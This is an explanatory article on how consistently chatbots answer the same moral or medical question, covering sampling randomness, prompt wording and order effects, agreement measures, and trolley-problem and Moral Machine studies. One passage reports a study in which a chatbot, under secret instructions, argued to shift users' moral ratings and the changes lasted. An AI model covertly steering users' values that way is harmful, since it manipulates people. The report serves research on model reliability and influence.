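# How consistently chatbots answer the same ethical or medical question, and what this means for allocation decisions

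## What it means for a chatbot to be consistent, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program trained on text that produces answers word by word, and a chatbot is such a model behind a chat interface. People ask chatbots for moral and medical advice, and researchers have begun testing them on decisions about who gets emergency housing or sees a doctor first. A consistent chatbot gives the same verdict each time it is given the same case. The verdict is the option it finally chooses, not the explanation it gives. Researchers usually measure consistency by asking a model the same question more than once, sometimes with alterations, and counting how often the verdict changes.

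In one test case, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave this case to 16 models in several wordings. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" in one wording and "He should not rob the store" in another, with the same facts both times. Eight American commercial models disagreed with the first statement in 60% of their answers, which amounts to advice against the robbery, and with the second in 98%, which reads as advice in favour of it.

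Some of that reversal may come from the answer format. The models had to state "agree" or "disagree" before giving reasons. Two annotators read a sample of 198 answers from the whole study and found that in 13% the reasoning contradicted the stated decision. Anyone measuring consistency therefore has to decide early whether to count the stated decision or the conclusion the reasoning supports as the verdict.

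### Why the same question gets different answers

A model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than looking up a stored verdict. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token in what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 when the model reaches its verdict, about three runs in ten will produce something else, and the explanation that follows will usually support whichever token was drawn.

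A setting called temperature controls how far the probabilities spread. With $y_i$ as the score of word $i$ and $T$ as the temperature,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose "yes" scores one point higher than "no" and no other word is possible. The probability of "yes" is then 88% at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring word approaches 100%, so a model at temperature zero should give identical answers to identical text.

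A chatbot often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", with further differences after that.

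The answers vary because computers round numbers, and the rounded total of a long sum depends on the order of addition. A server handles many people's requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order, so how busy the server is can slightly change the scores. When the engineers kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order took 42 seconds, compared with the usual 26.

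A tiny change in probabilities affects a chatbot's choice of word only when two words are almost equally likely. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these probabilities in four fairly small models. They found that a word's probability varied noticeably when it was between about 0.1 and 0.9, but very little when it was near 0 or 1. A model that strongly favours one verdict will keep to it, while one that is almost evenly split can change its verdict because other people are using the same server. Chatbot users may also have no control over temperature. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 does not let users set it.

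The question is only part of the model's input, which also includes everything said earlier in the chat and, commonly, hidden instructions that the company places before the conversation. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, show that such preceding text can affect how consistently a model answers. They gave a small Google model ambiguous moral dilemmas with the two options in one order and then the other. Its verdict flipped in 14.3% of pairs, but in 2.1% when four worked examples came before the dilemma. Companies also replace the model behind a service without announcing it, which is why Elkins and Chun want audits repeated after every update.

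### Five ways of asking again

The simplest test of consistency is to send a model the same text several times, which measures its repeatability. This test should come first because it sets the noise level for the others. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran 2,939 everyday disputes through four models and found that the models' judgments changed on 4 to 13% of exact repeats.

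They also tried adding or changing a detail that should not affect the decision, such as the weather. Together with removing a single sentence, these small edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Most of those flips were probably the same noise that appears when the identical question is repeated, rather than an effect of the edits.

Paraphrasing a question usually changes a chatbot's answers more than repeating it does, even with random sampling switched off. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of exact repeats, and in 57% of runs when the input varied slightly. These figures overstate how often a decision would change, because two different texts can give the same verdict. Elkins and Chun, who looked at decisions, likewise found that setting the temperature to zero did not make their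 models any less sensitive to wording.

A test that changes the order or labels of the options can mistake a position effect for consistency. Suppose a question lists "A. I refuse" on the first line and "B. I assist" on the second. A model may tend to pick whichever option comes first, or it may tend to pick the letter A. Zhou, Guo and colleagues point out in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* that a careless test will miss one of these tendencies. If the tester swaps only the letters, a model that always picks the first line still picks "I refuse" and looks perfectly consistent. If the tester moves whole lines, letters included, a model that always picks A also sticks with "I refuse" and looks perfectly consistent. Swapping the texts while leaving the letters in place exposes both tendencies. For Llama 2 13B, an older model, the consistency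 score on ambiguous dilemmas differed by almost 80 percentage points between the letter swap and the whole-line swap.

One would expect order flips mostly in near-ties, where the relevant reasons favour neither option clearly. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had two models judge which of two arguments was better. The larger model flipped in 16.6% of pairs that people rated about equal and 2.6% of pairs where people had a strong preference. For the smaller model, the rates were 35.1% and 22.7%, so a flip does not prove that the case was hard.

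In the last test, the tester keeps the facts fixed but changes the framing, for instance by asking "Is it permissible?" instead of "Should I?". *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models' moral preferences shifted depending on whether they had to agree with a single option or choose among several. Framing results are harder to interpret than paraphrase results because a person can coherently think an act is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it. Different answers to the two questions therefore aren't necessarily a fault.

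In all five tests the relevant facts stay the same. If they change, the verdict may have to change too. If a charity offers to pay for the daughter's operation, a model that still favours the robbery has failed to take the offer into account. Likewise, a model that chose a patient for a transplant should change its answer if new blood tests show that the patient's body would reject the organ. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which facts are relevant, and that depends on the criteria in force. A patient's age may be irrelevant under one hospital's rules and central under another's. Testers also have to check that their rewritten cases preserve the relevant facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers inspect 100 of their rewritten cases, and both judged that every one preserved the original conflict.

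### Variation and contradiction

A chatbot can have perfect repeatability and still contradict itself. For example, it might answer yes to both "Is it right to tell her?" and "Is it wrong to tell her?" every time in a hundred trials of each. Repeating only one of the questions would not reveal the contradiction, so the tester has to ask both and check whether the answers are compatible.

Elkins and Chun measure this by adding two rates. Let $p_0$ be the rate at which a model agrees with "He should" and $p_1$ the rate at which it agrees with "He should not". For a coherent respondent who has to choose, $p_0 + p_1 = 1$. A total above 1 means that the model sometimes accepts both sentences, and a total below 1 means that it sometimes rejects both. Averaged over all 14 dilemmas, the American commercial models' totals were within 0.08 of 1, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an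 average. In the robbery case, the same models agreed with the first sentence 40% of the time and with the second 2%, a total of 0.42.

"He should" and "he should not" are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false. Accepting both is therefore always a contradiction, but rejecting both is consistent if the answers treat robbing the store as allowed but not required. Annotators found that view in only one of the 198 answers they read, so it can't explain much of the pattern.

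Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, translated whole answers into logical formulas, with symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. They instructed three models to reason within one ethical school, such as utilitarianism, posed three variants of each scenario, and compared the formulas in pairs. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%. The top figure is a worst case from small, openly downloadable models. The variants also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differing answers may have been legitimate.

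### Counting agreement

Given a dilemma with options A and B, a chatbot might choose A nine times and B once in ten runs of one wording. In ten runs of a second wording with the same facts, it might choose A twice and B eight times.

The agreement rate is the share of pairs of answers that match. For $n$ runs of one text, of which $n_k$ end in verdict $k$, it is

$$P = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

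The first wording scores (9 × 8 + 1 × 0)/90, or 80%, and the second (2 × 1 + 8 × 7)/90, or 64%, so each is fairly repeatable. If we draw one answer from each wording, the two match when both are A (0.9 × 0.2) or both are B (0.1 × 0.8), which happens 26% of the time. The flip rate, the share of compared answers in which the verdict changes, is the remaining 74%. A tester would report that the model favours A after trying only the first wording, or B after trying only the second.

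Flip rates from different studies aren't always comparable, because researchers compare different things. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare each new verdict with the most common verdict from three earlier runs. In this example, the model's majority verdict flips from A to B.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers with verdict $k$. With two options it runs from 0 bits, when every answer is the same, to 1 bit for an even split. The first wording has an entropy of about 0.47 bits and the second about 0.72. Pool all twenty answers, eleven A and nine B, and it rises to 0.99, almost a coin toss. The average within a wording is only 0.60, so the remaining 0.40 bits come from the change of wording. That subtraction separates a model that is unsure however one asks from a model that is fairly sure each time and sure of different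 things.

The idea goes back to an early study, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, in which Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 moral scenarios, and put each one to 28 models in six question forms. Their consistency score is 1 minus the wording component (about 0.60 in the example). In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) compared answers to five paraphrases of each question, along with the moral rules behind those answers. They found that raising the temperature made answers to exact repeats less consistent but hardly affected consistency across paraphrases.

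Raw agreement has a known weakness: two runs that answered at random would still match some of the time. Kappa corrects for this.

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement across cases and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of answers. To find $P_e$, it multiplies each verdict's share in one set by its share in the other and adds up the products. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two answers per case. It finds $P_o$ by averaging the agreement rate $P$ over all cases, and $P_e$ by squaring each verdict's overall share and adding up the squares.

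Correcting for chance can make kappa very low when nearly all answers are the same. Suppose a model answers 100 cases twice, giving A both times in 94 cases, A then B in three, and B then A in three. Agreement is 94%. But each run is 97% A, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.97² + 0.03², about 94.2%, and kappa is slightly below zero. If the 94 matching cases had been half A and half B, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. Cases that nearly all get the same answer provide little evidence that the model can tell cases apart. The effect was milder for Elkins and Chun's human annotators, who agreed on 87% of labels but had a kappa of 0.70 because one label covered three quarters of the sample. It is safest to report both raw agreement and kappa, along with the share of each verdict.

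These measures suit a choice between a few options. Rankings of many people require other measures, such as the number of circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) and how closely one ranking agrees with the next.

### Consistency and validity

Validity is whether a verdict is right or well grounded. Inconsistency limits validity. If only one option in the worked example is correct, at most eleven of the twenty answers can be correct. If no option is wrong, as may happen in a true near-tie, the variation does not reduce accuracy, though the person who loses out because of it may well object.

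A model that answers A twenty times out of twenty is either right every time or wrong every time, and its consistency alone doesn't show which. Even a rule that gave every organ to whoever came first in the alphabet would be perfectly consistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) says that its own consistency checks cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

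Some evidence suggests that more consistent models are not necessarily more accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether their own output had it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. This correlation among ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

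De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a small model before and after training it to argue moral cases well, with the model itself judging the arguments. After training, it changed its answer less often when the options were reordered (6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%). Its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on a test that asks for the moral of a fable, where there is a correct answer. When it was separately given each side's account of the same everyday dispute, it sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training.

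## The trolley problem: contradictory advice in 2023 and the repeat tests of 2026

In the switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the good and harm they do overall, tend to accept both sacrifices because one death is better than five. Most people would pull the lever but wouldn't push the stranger. Followers of Kant object to the push because it uses a person merely as a means of stopping the trolley.

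On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several versions of the same question, such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023).

That result is out of date, because ChatGPT soon began to recognise the trolley problem and stopped recommending either option. It also doesn't measure consistency, because the researchers don't report how many times they asked or how the answers divided, so a flip rate can't be calculated. They changed the wording between attempts, so the contradiction could have come from the wording or from random sampling. Their questions also didn't say how the one person would die, so they didn't distinguish pulling the lever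 from pushing someone.

A week later, in the larger part of the study, the researchers recruited 1,851 US residents online. They showed each participant one of the two dilemmas and a screenshot of ChatGPT's advice for or against the sacrifice. Some participants knew that the advice came from a chatbot. For the others, the researchers removed every trace of ChatGPT from the same text and named a "moral advisor" as the source.

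The advice reversed the majority view on the footbridge dilemma. Of the participants who read ChatGPT's case for the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, against 25% of those who read its case against. When the same words were attributed to the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%, according to the same team's follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025). Advice also shifted opinion on whether to pull the lever.

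Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments participants believed they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have given much the same answers if people had been able to set it aside. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgments without advice.

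The experiment has two weaknesses. Nobody judged the dilemmas without advice, so the 38-point gap between people given opposite advice doesn't show how far either piece of advice moved them. The researchers also analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who could afterwards identify both the source of the advice and which side it took. They had announced this rule in advance, but people who ignored the advice may have been less likely to remember it, and excluding them would make the effect look larger. The follow-up used the same rule and found a similar gap among 1,269 people, 70% against 27%.

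### The 2026 retest

The later tests began with *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025), which compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers sent each dilemma to each model 1,000 times. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 41.5% of its replies and pushing the stranger in none, while o1-mini endorsed pulling the lever in 99.2% and pushing the stranger in 40.1%. The researchers asked whether models become more utilitarian as their logic improves, but acknowledged that they had used only one prompt per dilemma.

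Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, ran the same prompts again in March 2026 and then varied them. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so the retest used two other reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, alongside GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. All four are now old. The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. One variation swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", another described the scene instead of naming the problem, and a third changed the question to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?". Himmelreich sent each version to each model 100 times and did the same for the footbridge case.

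This is how often each model answered yes, endorsing the sacrifice, as a percentage of all its replies:

| Dilemma and model | Original | Yes/no order swapped | Scene described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Lever: GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Push: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
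| Push: GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Push: o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Push: o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

In the lever case, the supposed difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappears. GPT-4o mini, which does not use reasoning, endorsed pulling the lever every time on the original prompt. GPT-4o also endorsed it when the prompt described the scene or asked about permissibility, but not when only the order of "Yes" and "No" changed. Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's earlier low score to prompt confounds, which are features of a prompt that affect the answers but are not part of the moral question. The main suspected confound is the request for personal advice, "Should I?", which seems to have triggered the model's safety training. On the original prompt, 69% of GPT-4o's replies refused or gave no clear answer, and only 17% were a plain no.

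As Himmelreich prints them, the prompts that describe the scene or ask about permissibility also leave out the request for a death toll. That request may have contributed to the refusals, so the jump from 14% to 99% may not be entirely due to replacing "Should I?" with "Is it morally permissible?".

The results depend heavily on how one counts refusals. Himmelreich sorted replies into yes, no, discussion without a verdict, and outright refusal, and kept all four in the total, so every refusal lowers the yes rate. In the first batch of 1,000 GPT-4o replies about the lever, 30% were yes and 21% were no. Counting only the yes and no replies, 59% were yes. For o1-mini on the footbridge, leaving out refusals raises the yes rate from the 40% reported by Pfeffer and colleagues to 60%. Some replies opened with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length, and Himmelreich counted these as discussion.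 Treating them as refusals raises GPT-4o's refusal rate in the first batch from 14% to 44%, but the yes and no rates stay the same.

The footbridge results partly support the original claim. When the prompt described the scene, the two reasoning models endorsed pushing the stranger in 71% and 43% of replies, while the other two models never did. The original prompt hid this difference because the reasoning models mostly refused. However, GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, endorsed pushing most often of all, in 92% of replies, when asked whether it was permissible.

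GPT-4o's answers are not those of a consistent utilitarian, who would pull the lever to save five and also push the stranger. GPT-4o endorsed the push in none of 400 replies across the four wordings. Kahane (2015) argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that people's so-called utilitarian answers to these dilemmas usually reflect ordinary moral ideas, though researchers often take them as evidence of utilitarianism.

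### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

A model that gives different answers to "Should I pull the lever?" and "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" is not necessarily inconsistent, because an act can be permissible without being required. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, criticised experiments on people for blurring this distinction.

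People do respond to such differences in wording, though perhaps not strongly. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It’s not right but it’s permitted*, gave 660 people dilemmas in which a smaller wrong would prevent a greater harm. Participants judged the utilitarian option more harshly when asked whether the person should choose it than when asked whether it was impermissible. An earlier study of 740 people, *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010), found that it made little difference whether the question used "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", but did not test "should". In research on chatbots, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" as separate questions and compares the answers.

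The defence works well for GPT-4o mini on the footbridge. The model answered yes to "Should I push?" in 7% of replies and called the push permissible in 92%, which is a coherent position, though few people hold it.

The defence that the model treated pulling the lever as allowed but optional fits GPT-4o's answers badly. If it had, it should have answered "Should I pull the lever?" with a no or explained that the choice was open, but it mostly declined to give a verdict. When the prompt described the scene, it answered yes to the same question 100 times out of 100. The defence cannot explain this rise from 14%, because the moral question had not changed. GPT-4o already had the facts that mattered without the description, since its clear answers to the original prompt came with the right death tolls, one for yes and five for no, although a few replies did ask which scenario the user meant.

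Distinguishing "should" from "permissible" makes the reasoning models' answers harder to defend. Whatever one should do must also be permissible, so a model ought to answer yes to the permissibility question at least as often as to the "should" question. Yet o3 endorsed pushing the stranger in 43% of replies when the prompt described the scene and asked "Should I?", and called it permissible in only 9% when the prompt just named the dilemma. For o3-mini the figures were 71% and 53%. The description may well account for the gap, but that would mean the verdict changes with the wording, rather than with the moral concept in the question.

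The defence doesn't apply to exact repeats, because nothing in the question changes. In the first batch of lever replies, GPT-4o answered yes 303 times and no 207 times to identical text. Two clear answers drawn at random would disagree about 48% of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses. Swapping the order of "Yes" and "No" also leaves the moral question unchanged, but GPT-4o mini's result for the lever fell by 12 points.

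Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original lever prompt on 5 March and again on 14 March, with the same model version and settings, and the share of yes replies fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the drop came from a rise in replies without a verdict, from 49% to 69%. Among clear answers, the share of yes fell from 59% to 45%, but the second batch had only 31 clear answers, so that fall could be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or some other part of the service. OpenAI returns a code with each reply that might have shown whether it had, but Himmelreich had not recorded it.

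The original prompt alone would have led a researcher to conclude that GPT-4o was undecided about pulling the lever or unwilling to discuss it, while the described version alone would have suggested that it always favours pulling. Neither prompt is better evidence of the model's moral view. The model may not have one, since Himmelreich's data are equally compatible with a model that constructs a new answer from the contents of each prompt. Supporting a claim about what a model thinks is right therefore requires testing several wordings repeatedly, preferably on different days.

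### Influence without a settled view

In their 2025 follow-up, Krügel and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were what made people follow its advice. They removed the arguments from its answers and left only the recommendation. With this bare advice, 77% of participants thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT favored pushing, and 23% when it opposed it. With the arguments included, the figures were 70% and 27%. Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they were no more likely to follow it. The researchers' explanation is that people find a dilemma uncomfortable, accept any recommendation as a way out, and justify it to themselves afterwards.

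A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people in Russia answer 18 trolley-type dilemmas. Some first heard recorded messages in a synthetic voice, which they believed came from an independent AI system. On most of the dilemmas, the supposed AI chose an option that went against common moral opinion. People followed it more when it gave a sentence or two of reasons, and it then influenced them about as much as a group of human actors who all gave the same answer. The two results may not conflict, because the groups were small and hearing a voice 18 times is quite different from reading one screenshot. In both experiments, advice that gave reasons influenced people.

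The influence may also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was high and for strictness if it was low. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and were 6.8 two weeks later, while low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, and the acts used for comparison are a weak check on this drift because they started close to the middle, although the researchers say further analyses ruled it out as the explanation. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, so the results may not apply to chatbots whose answers simply vary.

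In the 2022 experiment, each participant saw only one of ChatGPT's answers, so those who read an argument for pushing the stranger could not tell from it that the same chatbot had also argued the opposite. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot did little to reduce its effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that users also ask the chatbot for arguments on the other side.

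## Moral dilemmas with relabelled options and reversed questions

Relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can reverse a model's choice between them. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found this with dilemmas based on the Moral Machine experiment, which surveyed the public about what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one, the car can continue ahead and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red light, or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The prompt asks which case is better for autonomous driving and tells the model to answer with one word.

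Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put dilemmas of this kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The people and animals at risk differed in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. Takemoto also varied whether the car swerved, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were obeying the law. For each characteristic, Takemoto calculated how much more often a model spared one kind of character than the other. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising.

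Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with a small version of Llama 2 on 50,000 dilemmas and got virtually the same results. When they changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", the model either failed to choose or picked "(B)" almost every time, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

That puzzled them, because a model that always picks "(B)" should show no preferences. Preferences appeared because Takemoto's program had not spread the characteristics evenly between the two options. When the groups differed in size, the first option spared the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always picked the first option would therefore spare the larger group in 75% of these dilemmas and the smaller group in 25%, and so appear to have a 50-point preference for saving more lives. A model that always picked the second would appear to have a 50-point preference for saving fewer.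 The other characteristics of the victims were distributed about as unevenly.

This explains the "(B)" results better than the results with the original labels. With those labels, Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in 53% of its valid answers. If it favored "Case 1" equally in every kind of dilemma, that would create only a 3-point preference for saving more lives.

When Oh and Demberg balanced the options and tested more models, one version of the OLMo model chose "Case 2" 99% of the time and showed almost no preference on most characteristics. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had clearer preferences, but on many characteristics these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

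### Small changes to the prompt

The researchers then made small changes to the prompt for four openly downloadable models. The table gives the flip rate for each change, as a percentage of the dilemmas in which the model made a valid choice both times.

| Change to the original prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
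| Labels swapped, scenarios left in place | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| Scenarios swapped, labels left in place | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Two vertical bars between sections | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| "Can you respond with one word only?" | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| "Better for you" instead of "for autonomous driving" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |
| "Never ever start your response with 'I'" | 87 | 6 | 34 | 12 |

The last change was meant to stop replies such as "I cannot choose". Combined with the lettered labels, it made Llama 2 flip in 97% of dilemmas, far more than the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 2 had mostly chosen "Case 1" before these changes and always chose "(B)" after them.

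Mistral rarely flipped when the labels were swapped, but it did when the scenarios changed places, which suggests that it was following the order of the options. Oh and Demberg instead attribute its results to a preference for a particular label, but a model that always chose "Case 1" would have flipped when the labels were swapped.

These rates include some random variation because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6. They don't report how often answers flipped when the exact same prompt was repeated, so it is hard to say how much of Llama 3.1 70B's 11% came from the vertical bars.

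Counting both kinds of label, the prompt had 16 versions. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same verdict in all 16 for 12.6% of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B for 1.3%, and the other two models for almost none. This is a strict test, because a model that gave its usual verdict 90% of the time, independently for each version, would give 16 matching answers in only about 19% of dilemmas.

Llama 3.1 70B was much more consistent on some characteristics than on others. For pairs of options that differed in only one characteristic, the researchers compared its answers to the original prompt, a changed prompt, and the same changed prompt with lettered options. They counted a flip if the three answers did not all match, which would happen 75% of the time with coin tosses. The average flip rate was 16% for humans against pets and 22% for more lives against fewer, but 59% for age and 70% for men against women. The model's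 choices between men and women were almost as inconsistent as coin tosses, and many people would say neither should have priority.

Oh and Demberg also tested whether the models could follow the instructions by asking questions with an obvious answer, in which the same people either die or survive. Llama 3.1 70B chose survival 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with letters. The researchers conclude that larger models understand the task but cannot weigh moral values reliably. However, the model answered all 16 versions correctly for only 65% of these easy questions, so the format probably caused some of its inconsistency on the dilemmas, especially when the prompt listed "(B)" before "(A)".

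Oh and Demberg say that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld", because the options were unbalanced and trivial changes to the prompt altered the results. Their evidence is strong for Llama 2 and for characteristics such as age and fitness. It is weaker for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they tested on balanced dilemmas but not with the changed prompts. It is also weaker for the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer, which stayed fairly consistent in the largest model they tested with those prompts.

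### Swapping the order and averaging

Testers can separate a position effect from a preference by asking each question in both orders. Zhou and colleagues had already used such swaps to test models' moral consistency. Let $p_1$ be the rate at which a model chooses an option listed first, and $p_2$ the rate at which it chooses the same option listed second. Then

$$\text{preference} = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

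If a model chooses an option 90% of the time when it is listed in one position and 50% of the time in the other, it chooses that option 70% of the time on average, and the option's position moves that figure up or down by 20 points.

The average over both orders can be misleading on its own. A model that always picks the first option chooses a given option 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other. That averages 50%, the same as for a model that chooses at random. But a user normally asks in only one order. If the options were two patients, the model would always choose the one listed first, although the average would suggest that it treated them equally. Averaging the position effect over many dilemmas can also hide it, because a preference for the first option in some dilemmas can cancel out a preference for the second in others.

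Position effects are also hard to detect when a model strongly favours one option. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, describes this with the formula

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the model favours an option, on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang estimates it from the model's ratings of each option rather than from its choices. The push from the question's form is $m$, which is positive when the form favours the option and negative when it works against it, and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other. Suppose the push has a size of 0.3 and $s$ is 0.2. In a tie ($\theta = 0$), the model chooses the option 82% of the time when the form favours it and 18% when the form works against it. If the model strongly favours the option ($\theta = 1$), the rates are 99.8% and 97%. Reversing the same push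 changes the rate by 64 percentage points in the tie but by only 3 in the clear case.

A model can therefore look consistent because few of the test cases are close for it. On Huang's dilemmas, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini (with reasoning switched off) both had average effects near zero. Only three of the 18 dilemmas were close for Gemini, and the formula suggests that it was quite susceptible to the form of the question. For GPT-5.4 mini, 17 of the 18 were close and its answers still hardly changed, which is good evidence of consistency.

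### Answering "no" to both questions

Suppose someone is on an important call when a roommate needs help, and the only options are to leave or stay on the call. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave to help?" and "Do you stay on the call?" contradicts itself, because the first answer means staying and the second means leaving. We can tell that one answer is wrong without deciding whether the roommate or the call matters more.

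The same applies to "Should I act?" and "Should I refrain?" if the user wants to know which to do. Answering "no" to both would be coherent only if "no" meant "you don't have to", as when robbing the store is allowed but not required.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines two tendencies that could produce such answers. One is omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing. The other is what the paper calls a yes–no bias, which in most of the models was a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. Both lead to "no" when the question is "Do you leave to help?", so that question alone can't distinguish them. The tester also has to ask the reverse question, and then change the situation so that helping requires no action, for example by having the roommate ask for help before the call has begun. The table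 shows how a model with only one of these tendencies would answer.

| Tendency | On the call: "Leave to help?" | On the call: "Stay on the call?" | With the roommate: "Leave for the call?" | With the roommate: "Stay and help?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours helping | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Favours doing nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Favours "no" | No | No | No | No |

Omission bias shows up only when situations are compared, because whether the model helps depends on what would happen anyway. Its answers within each situation don't contradict each other. Some people would defend this pattern, since many think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. It is much harder to defend a verdict that changes when the question is reworded so that "no" stands for the other option.

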